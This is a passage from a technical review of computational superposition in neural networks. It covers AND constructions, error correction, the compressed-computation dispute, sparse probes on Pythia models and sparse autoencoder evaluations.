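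This relies on only one pair occurring at a time. If two pairs occurred together, up to six neurons would be active. Six neurons contain 20 sets of three, so as many as 18 absent pairs would also reach a sum of 3.

The bigger problem is getting the neurons to fire for the right pairs. Each neuron belongs to 99 × 98 / 2 = 4,851 sets. If every set is in use, the neuron has to fire for 4,851 pairs and not for the other 156,849. But it fires only when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and each word in the pair adds a fixed number to that sum. Suppose the neuron has to fire for "high school" and "middle class" but not for "high class" or "middle school". The sums for the first two pairs must total more than twice the threshold, while the sums for the other two must total at most twice the threshold. Both totals add up the same four numbers, so no choice of weights works. If we assign sets to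 pairs arbitrarily, conflicts like this will be common.

A network could avoid some conflicts by choosing the sets carefully. It could also let neurons fire for some wrong pairs, as long as the three neurons of a wrong pair never all fire together.

### Recognising first and last names

In 2026, two researchers built a small network by hand that works in this second way. It receives a first name and a last name, and must output whether together they name one of eight famous athletes. The network has six neurons. We can describe its design by giving each athlete a three-digit binary number, from 000 to 111. For each digit, one neuron covers the four athletes with a 1 in that place and another covers the four with a 0. Each neuron has a weight of 1 for the first and last names of its four athletes and a bias of −1, so it fires when it receives a first name and a last name that both come from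 those athletes, even if they come from different ones.

"Babe Ruth" activates the three neurons for his number, and their sum of 3 exceeds the threshold of 2.5. "Peyton Ruth" activates two neurons, and "Babe Jordan" activates none. Each neuron fires for 16 combinations of names, only four of which are valid. But any two athletes differ in at least one digit, so an invalid combination never activates more than two neurons. This design needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes, but it saves no neurons for four athletes because it needs four.

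The researchers then trained a six-neuron network on the same task. Only a couple of its neurons used this mechanism, while others formed pairs that detected wrong combinations. The network gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, such as +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. A valid combination adds up to zero, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron in the pair fires for positive sums and the other for negative sums, so exactly one fires for any wrong combination.

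Two such neurons can solve the whole task for any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a name and the scores are precise enough. The researchers built this network by hand too. Training two neurons also found the solution reliably when the scores started out negative, but otherwise training needed help, such as the noise from small batches of examples.

The two-neuron network computes a single feature, whether the names match, and discards which athlete they belong to, so it does not use superposition. In the six-neuron design, the active neurons still identify the athlete, which a later layer would need to recall a fact about that person. The researchers expect trained networks to use the first mechanism alone in some cases, but they haven't found an example. Recognising more pairs than there are neurons is therefore weak evidence of computational superposition.

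### Computing the AND of every pair

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general task, in which several features may be present at once and the layer has to compute the AND of every pair. In its notation, m is the number of features, d is the number of neurons and s is the largest number of features present at once. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

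One construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer reads "A and B" by averaging the outputs of all neurons connected to both A and B.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons are then connected to any given pair, and each neuron serves about 1,225 pairs. With three features present, the readings are on average:

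| Features present | Reading of "A and B" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
| A and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three others | 0.007 | 0 |

When A is present without its partner but with two other features, most of the 25 neurons receive only A and stay silent. A few are also connected to one of the other features and fire wrongly, but averaging makes their effect small. Among half a million pairs, however, some will by chance have more of these overlapping connections and give much worse readings.

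To keep every reading within an error ε, Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. When s is fixed, the number of neurons then only has to grow in proportion to log⁸m/ε². This is far slower than the number of pairs grows, but log⁸m can still be large. Shi and colleagues calculate that it is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. At an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constant factors, which is more than the 500 billion needed to give each pair its own neuron. The theorem shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a useful estimate for a network of realistic size.

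So far, the layer has received each feature separately. In a transformer, the features would already be in superposition in the residual stream. If the stream also has d dimensions, reading each feature would give an error of about 1/√d. Each neuron connects to about m/√d features, ignoring logarithms, and adds up their errors. If the errors have random signs, their sum is about √m/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million features. Hänni and colleagues give the m^(2/3) figure in their abstract, although their theorem for a single layer gives a smaller one, of order √m/ε².

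Even random weights can make every AND readable. Suppose each neuron has a random positive or negative weight for each feature. We can read "A and B" by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If both features are present, they push a same-sign neuron further up or down, but partly cancel in an opposite-sign neuron. ReLU keeps the upward pushes and cuts off the downward ones, so the same-sign neurons have a higher average output. If A or B is absent, the two groups have the same average output. Hänni and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

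This result means that a linear probe could find "A and B" in a layer simply because random weights make it readable, even if no later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers have been able to read arbitrary combinations of features from language models.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the same task and limited the number of neurons to encourage sharing. The networks learned dense circuits instead of the sparse construction. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fell into four classes according to how they responded to the two inputs, and a weighted sum of the classes approximated the AND.

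### Correcting errors between layers

The AND construction leaves small errors in every reading, and a network that uses its outputs in further computations has to keep those errors from growing. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to stay within ε of 0 or 1. Requiring only that a threshold separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it would not be enough, because inputs on the two sides could be arbitrarily close together, and a layer with finite weights could not move them all a fixed distance apart.

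They insert an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. This layer reads every feature from the noisy activations and writes it to a new random set of about √(d/s) neurons, adding 1 to some of them and −1 to others. If no two active features share a neuron, each neuron should then contain −1, 0 or 1. Where two do share one, it should contain −2, 0 or 2. The layer rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, so 1.2 becomes 1 and −0.2 becomes 0. A few ReLUs are enough to build the rounding function. For instance,

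3 · ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 · ReLU(x − 2/3)

is 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. As long as the error at each neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. The new directions still overlap, so reading them produces some interference, but the old errors are gone.

Rounding fails if the total interference at a neuron is too large. Each neuron again adds up errors from about m/√d features, so d has to exceed about m^(2/3). Rounding also fails if three or more active features share a neuron and take its value beyond 2 or −2. With 10,000 neurons and ten active features, each feature uses about 32 neurons, so three active features will rarely share any neuron in the layer.

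A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a many-layered circuit of ANDs and similar operations. For a circuit with m operations in each layer, the network needs about m^(2/3) · s² neurons per layer, again ignoring logarithms, and twice as many layers as the circuit. It may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof is only a sketch with draft supporting material, so this result is less secure than the one for a single layer.

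There is weak evidence of error correction in a real model. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found regions around activation vectors in which small changes hardly affected the model's output. A network that removes small errors should behave this way, but other mechanisms could produce the same effect.

### How many features a layer can compute

Computing all pairwise ANDs is one fixed task, but a language model has to compute the particular features it learned from its data. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) ask how large a network must be so that, for any ordered list of ANDs, some choice of weights makes it compute that list in order.

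Their lower bound is based on counting. A list of m′ different ANDs can be put in m′! orders, and each order is a different task that needs different weights. Specifying one order takes about m′ log m′ bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with d² weights, and every weight holds a fixed number of bits, then d² must be at least of order m′ log m′, so the number of neurons, d, must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). For a million ANDs, this is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constants. By contrast, if the number of features present at once is fixed, a layer can represent a million features in a number of dimensions proportional to log m′, which is about 20.

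A layer of d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features, whereas d dimensions can represent exponentially many. A similar bound applies even if the network only has to be right on more than half of a suitable set of inputs. The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. It also assumes a network design that can handle every list of features, so a particular list with a simple pattern might need far fewer neurons.

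Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the set output 1 if both inputs are present and 0 if only one is. The sets overlap, which causes small errors, but the next layer averages the neurons in each set and a threshold removes the remaining error. The final answers are exact, so later layers can use them without errors building up.

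This works best when each input takes part in few ANDs, because an input that takes part in many would send signals to too many sets. For these inputs, Adler and Shavit use a version closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, in which each input has a set and the overlap of two sets computes the AND of their inputs. The basic construction allows at most two inputs to be present. Allowing v inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2^v · log m, and for ten inputs the first two factors alone come to more than 10,000. In later work with Dan Alistarh, Adler and Shavit found patterns in small trained networks that resemble the first version, in which each output has a set.

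The lower bound is consistent with the construction of Hänni and colleagues, which computes about m²/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. Their network always makes every AND readable, so its weights don't have to specify a list of which ones to compute. The next layer selects the useful ones, using weights that their count of neurons doesn't include. For arbitrary learned features, the number of weights is a better guide to how much a network can compute than the number of neurons.

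### Many small networks inside a large one

The same idea extends from ANDs to whole networks. Suppose there are T small networks, each with several layers of w neurons, and a large network with d neurons in each layer. If each small network had its own neurons, only d/w small networks would fit. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a way to fit many more when only s of them are active on any input.

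The construction copies each neuron of a small network to several neurons in the large network. Two neurons from the same small network never share a large-network neuron, and two neurons from different small networks share at most one. A later layer reads a small network's neuron by averaging its copies. If there are six copies, another small network can disturb only one of them, so it can change the average by at most a sixth of the disturbing signal. The construction also changes which small networks share neurons from layer to layer, because otherwise the same networks would keep disturbing each other.

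According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the number of small networks that fit is about

T ≈ d² / (s²w²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 large neurons, small networks of width 10 and five active at a time, this gives 40,000, compared with 1,000 if they don't share neurons. The total number of weights in the small networks must remain below the number in the large one. If the large layer only had to store the activations of the small networks, without computing anything from them, the number could grow exponentially with d.

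The difference arises because a small network's weights remain in place when it is inactive. Signals from active networks leak into inactive ones, which process them with their own weights and return them as noise in the next layer, so the noise comes from all T networks, not only the s active ones. The error calculation for an earlier version of the construction was wrong, and errors would have grown too large over several layers. The corrected version assumes that inactive networks ignore small disturbances, which stops most of the leakage. In *Rotations in Superposition*, a hand-coded follow-up, the design had room for only six copies before two small networks would have had to share more than one neuron. A reader pointed out that inactive networks sometimes switched on by mistake, contrary to the assumption.

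The worst errors appear only from the second layer onwards. In the first layer, a designer or a training process can place the inputs wherever interference is lowest, but later layers must use the outputs of earlier layers. Single-layer toy models therefore leave out the hardest part of the problem.

### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions show what a network could do with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network that seemed to compute in superposition. The network has 50 neurons and 100 inputs, which are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix assigns each input a direction in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. For each input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). The residual stream already carries x, so the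 neurons apparently only have to add the 100 ReLUs.

A simple solution gives each of 50 inputs its own neuron and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is present, its average squared error is 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 ReLUs. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution might depend less on sparse inputs than computational superposition should.

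Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, so the residual stream returns each input mixed with small amounts of the others. To get the right output, the neurons have to correct this mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. For a list of inputs x, their target is

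ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections. Bhagat and colleagues trained the neurons directly on this target and obtained the same results as the original network. They could then change M without changing the rest of the task.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. With random values in M, the loss fell as their standard deviation increased to about 0.03, then rose again. A network that had already learned the mixed task returned immediately to the loss of the simple solution when training continued with M set to zero, so the mixing had not just helped training find a good way of computing 100 ReLUs. The neurons' input and output directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

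The evidence suggests that the network gained its advantage from the mixing term but doesn't fully explain how. Bhagat and colleagues constructed weights from M alone that beat the 0.0833 baseline but didn't match the trained network. That baseline is exact only for the unmixed task, and they did not adjust it for the mixed one. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single training runs without error bars.

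In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim produced a better example by changing the loss function. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the residual connection, so that 50 neurons had to compute exactly 100 ReLUs. Each input was present 2 per cent of the time. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

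Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes large errors much more than squaring does. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one output and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The total squared error is almost the same either way, at 1 and 0.98. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error gives a much lower loss. To measure how unevenly a network treated its inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the 100 errors by their mean. The result was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents they tried from 2.5 to 8.

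The trained network gives each input a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. Each input connects to the neurons in its set with a weight of about 0.34 and to the others with a weight of about −0.02. When one positive input is present, only the neurons in its set fire. The output weights nearly reverse this step by reconstructing each input mainly from the neurons in its set.

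Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by taking the activations that one input produced and placing them on the same number of neurons belonging to another input. The strongest output then always belonged to the second input, so the choice of active neurons determines which output the network produces.

They also rebuilt the network with only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. The table compares the loss of several networks with that of the trained one.

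| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Three numbers, with the trained network's sets | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, with designed sets of five neurons and small overlaps | 1.12 |
| 50 ReLUs computed exactly, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random weights | 56 |

The designed sets work about as well as the learned ones, so the exact choice of neurons matters little if the overlaps are small. The remaining difference comes from variations in the weights that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't fully understand. Sharing neurons also lowers the network's outputs for positive inputs to about 81 per cent of the correct values, because smaller outputs reduce the interference with the many inputs that are absent.

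This is good evidence that training can produce computational superposition, and the sets of neurons resemble those in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. In a concurrent experiment, Gibson also found binary codes in a one-layer network trained to identify which inputs were present. But language models minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, rather than squared errors or their fourth powers, and it is unclear which of the two solutions this loss favours inside a feed-forward layer. The network also has only one layer, so it never has to stop errors from accumulating across layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a similarly even spread of errors with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, but they didn't check whether the larger network used the same code.

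## Evidence for superposition in trained language models

Nobody can list all of a language model's features, so researchers look for indirect evidence that the features outnumber the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a model represents more features than it has neurons. The second is that training tends to give each feature its own neuron if there is room, and otherwise builds features from small groups of shared neurons. The second claim is needed because a rotated code, in which features don't line up with individual neurons, also produces polysemantic neurons.

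The first claim, that language models have more features than neurons, is supported by an argument but not by a count of features. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. A name usually takes two or more tokens, and a sum of token embeddings can't represent every combination separately. The model therefore needs neurons that detect the combination before it can add information about the person. Common phrases and other repeated patterns add many more features. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a guess about what information GPT-3 stores and on counting each person as a separate feature.

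### Sparse probes

Most of their evidence concerns the second claim and comes from k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use at most k neurons. Such a probe computes

score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₖaₖ + constant

where each a is a neuron's activation and each c is a learned weight, and it predicts that the feature is present if the score is above zero. With k = 1, the probe shows whether a single neuron is enough. Raising k shows how many neurons a good prediction needs.

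Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer with 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues narrowed the candidates to 50 neurons and then used an exact search. They also tried several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation when the feature is present and when it is absent, and it worked about as well as the exact search.

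They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. Averaged over models and features, probes scored 0.83 on the best single neuron, 0.57 on a random neuron, and 0.76 on eight random neurons. Information about a feature is therefore easy to find in neurons with no special connection to it, so a good probe score alone is weak evidence of how the model represents the feature.

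The study covered over 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons.

### Three neurons for "social security"

To look for superposition, Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". They left out phrases in which one word made the other easy to guess. For each phrase, they collected short snippets that ended with the whole phrase, with the first word followed by something else, or with the second word preceded by something else. The probes used neuron activations at the last token. A neuron that responded to every "security" would be a poor detector of "social security",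 because it would also fire for "national security".

For every phrase, the researchers found many neurons that each separated the phrase almost perfectly from these near misses. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to part of "International Covenant". When they searched 10 billion tokens for the inputs that activated this neuron most, 16 of the top 20 were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those examples would have labelled it a neuron for a German word fragment.

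Three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B fired for "social security" but usually not when only one of the two words was present. Each also fired for other phrases, sometimes more strongly, so no threshold on a single neuron could pick out "social security". Adding the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
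|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second phrase | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Third phrase | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth phrase | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three neurons responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security", but no other phrase activates all three strongly, so a threshold of 5 on the sum of their activations is enough to detect "social security". By the same principle, overlapping sets of neurons could represent 161,700 word pairs with 100 neurons. This suits phrases because only one can end at any given token. Phrases are also easy to detect, since only the current word and the previous one matter. Whether a text is in French, by contrast, depends on many small clues, which leaves more borderline cases.

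Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model, and they gave similar examples for all 21 phrases in early layers of Pythia 1B. The example shows several polysemantic neurons together identifying a feature that none of them identifies alone. But 21 phrases are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in one of that model's layers, so the experiment doesn't establish that features outnumber neurons. That claim still depends on the argument about names and phrases.

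### Do the neuron axes matter?

If features lay at arbitrary angles to the neurons, a single neuron would be no better at predicting a phrase than a random mixture of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activations in early layers of Pythia 1B by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the neurons in the layer. They trained one-coordinate probes on the original and the mixed activations and compared the 50 best probes from each, repeating the comparison with five random matrices.

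The real neurons predicted the phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, and many others were weaker but still fairly good predictors. This is evidence against a code that ignores the neuron axes. The advantage may be larger than the experiment suggests, because the probes only had to distinguish each phrase from near misses, and a random mixture can do this partly by picking up the general topic.

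They also varied k to see how many neurons the model might use for a phrase. The probe's error fell steadily as k grew, then abruptly levelled off. The researchers suggest that the k at which this happened may indicate how many neurons the model uses. That number could be well above what is needed to classify the phrase correctly, because later layers benefit from a wide gap between the weakest true signal and the strongest false one.

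### A signature in the weights

Probing every possible phrase is impossible, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a trace of superposition in the weights themselves. Suppose a layer stores n features in two dimensions, only one feature is ever present, and the readout is the toy model's ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The features can sit at equal distances around a circle of radius α. When one is present, its own reading should be 1 and its nearest neighbour's should be 0, which requires

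α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)). As neighbouring vectors get closer together, they must be longer to keep their readings apart, and the bias must be more negative to remove the unwanted part.

| Features in two dimensions | Vector length α | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

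Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the length of each neuron's input vector by its bias, in every layer of all seven models. Strongly negative products were concentrated in the early layers. They concluded from this and the probing results that roughly the first quarter of feed-forward layers use much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to only one kind of text, such as French.

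This evidence is weaker than the probing results. The circle describes features stored in two dimensions and gives each feature its own neuron for the readout, so it models the residual stream, not features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that other causes could produce the same weights. One possible cause is the task itself. A neuron that detects a single phrase by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) needs a negative bias even if it does nothing else, and a stronger response requires larger weights and a more negative bias. If early layers mainly join tokens into words and phrases, they could show much of this pattern without superposition.

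### Composition instead of superposition

A feature that takes several neurons to predict may be a combination of simpler features, each with its own neuron, rather than a feature in superposition. For example, a model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A one-neuron probe would do badly and a three-neuron probe would do well, as with superposition, even though all three neurons are monosemantic.

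"Athlete" could similarly be a collection of neurons for different sports. This is easier to distinguish from superposition, because a given athlete activates only one of the neurons, whereas neurons that share a feature in superposition fire together. Checking whether neurons fire together can't distinguish superposition from a combination such as "living female footballer", because the neurons for all three properties also fire together.

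The near misses for "social security" rule out the most obvious combination, a neuron for "social" plus a neuron for "security". The neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases, which makes it unlikely that each represents one simple property. But "unrelated" is a human judgement, and labels can change when researchers look at more text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. On other text, most responded to anything about the sport, and the one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

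### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can only look for features that researchers have named in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector h, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each entry of f is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on latent size that keeps most latents at zero. The approach resembles the sparse coding that found separate senses of "tie" in word vectors.

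If a model stores many sparse features in overlapping directions, an autoencoder with more latents than activation dimensions might recover them. The first studies of this kind used small models, including one with a single layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model.

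| Latents in the dictionary | Inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Anthropic doesn't publish the width of the model, but even large models have only tens of thousands of dimensions, so the latents that were ever active far outnumber the model's dimensions. Many latents had a clear meaning. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Raising or lowering some latents changed the model's output in ways that matched their meaning. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

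These results fit superposition well, but researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete and say they lack rigorous ways to check whether it captures the model's computations.

### Why a dictionary is not a list of features

The penalty on the latents can favour a large dictionary even when there is no superposition. Suppose a model represents 100 colours and 100 shapes in 200 dimensions, with all the directions at right angles, and each input has one colour and one shape, both with strength 1. A dictionary with 200 latents describes a red square with two active latents, and the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with one latent for every combination has 10,000 latents, and describes the red square with a single latent that points halfway between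 the two directions and has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the larger one has a lower penalty, so training favours it even though it has 50 times as many latents as there are features.

Something similar may happen in real models, where larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several more specific ones. This is called feature splitting. In a related failure, feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates in its place. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can score well in standard evaluations even when it splits a single feature of the network into several latents.

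Dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. At that limit, the error vector is about 0.59 times as long as the typical difference between an activation vector and the average, since √0.35 is about 0.59. The unexplained part might consist of rarer features that a larger dictionary would capture, or of something that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

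The latents also depend on the random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 latents were trained on a feed-forward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents had a counterpart in another run. Paulo and Belrose found this dependence in three language models, and it was stronger with TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of latents to be active, than with the older ReLU type. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses.

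The differences between runs may matter less than one would expect from the 30 per cent figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In experiments on artificial data, separate runs could find the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. For example, if a feature occupies a plane, many pairs of axes describe it equally well, and each run may find a different pair. The plane is a reproducible part of the model, but the number and direction of the latents inside it are partly arbitrary.

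### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

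When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One found only three of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine similarity of 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. TopK was the most accurate type here, but it was the less stable one in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

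The second test used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, two real language models whose true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues gave each latent a random direction and trained the rest of the autoencoder normally. The directions stayed fixed in one version, while in another, training could adjust them as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

The second version scored close to fully trained autoencoders, explaining 79 per cent of the variance compared with their 85 per cent. To measure interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict which of 100 text samples activated it. The predictions were 88 per cent accurate for the restricted latents and 90 per cent for the fully trained ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The restricted autoencoders also did as well as the fully trained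 ones in a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

However, training could keep each latent at a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still move it a long way towards a real feature. A direction with that similarity to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the start, whereas two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent, and the editing score fell from between 0.72 and 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.62. The fixed version matched the trained one, at 0.70, only on a test that predicted a concept from a single latent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

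Learned directions therefore do help, but standard scores barely distinguish good directions from mediocre ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. Millions of readable latents are thus weaker evidence of millions of features, and so of superposition, than they first appear. Some latents provide better evidence because they recur between runs, respond to one concept in many forms and change the model's output in the expected way. But nobody has shown that the latents which pass all these tests outnumber the dimensions of the layer.

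### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers usually train autoencoders because neurons seem too tangled to study directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. (This is Aryaman Arora, not the Arora who worked on word vectors.) They compared circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", and their main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

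Researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb form and took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. To test whether the circuit was faithful, they fixed every other neuron at its average activation and checked whether the preference remained. To test whether it was complete, they fixed only the circuit's neurons and checked whether the preference disappeared. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to come close to a perfect result on both tests. Getting the same result with autoencoder latents took about the same number.

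Two changes removed the advantage that autoencoders had shown in earlier comparisons. Researchers had often measured a feed-forward layer after W_out had mixed its neurons together, in coordinates that have no special meaning. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating contributions, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given input, closed the remaining gap.

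Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron in the capital group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

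None of this contradicts superposition. In the code with 161,700 word pairs, tracing a single pair would reveal a circuit of only three neurons, although each of those neurons serves 4,851 pairs. A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one task, but not how many other tasks use the same neurons. The agreement test also used sentences from only four templates, so most of the features that might share those neurons never appeared. Tracing thousands of unrelated tasks and counting how many use each neuron would provide better evidence about superposition.

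The result is evidence against a code that spreads every feature thinly over a whole layer. This is consistent with the random-mixture test on the Pythia models, where individual neurons carried more information than mixtures. The result also weakens one argument for superposition, that researchers need autoencoders to find simple units because neurons are unusable. Small groups of neurons worked as well as autoencoders, at least on these tasks.

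### Superposition and scaling laws

Scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss (its prediction error) falls regularly as the model grows, provide a different kind of evidence. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training term that either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes them towards length 1.

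With little superposition, a layer of m dimensions represents about m of the most common features, and the loss comes from the features it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the total frequency of the missing features, and so the loss, falls roughly in proportion to 1/m^(a−1). When a is 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent. With strong superposition, the layer represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlap between directions. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This halving held for many frequency patterns, except when a few features were much more common than the others.

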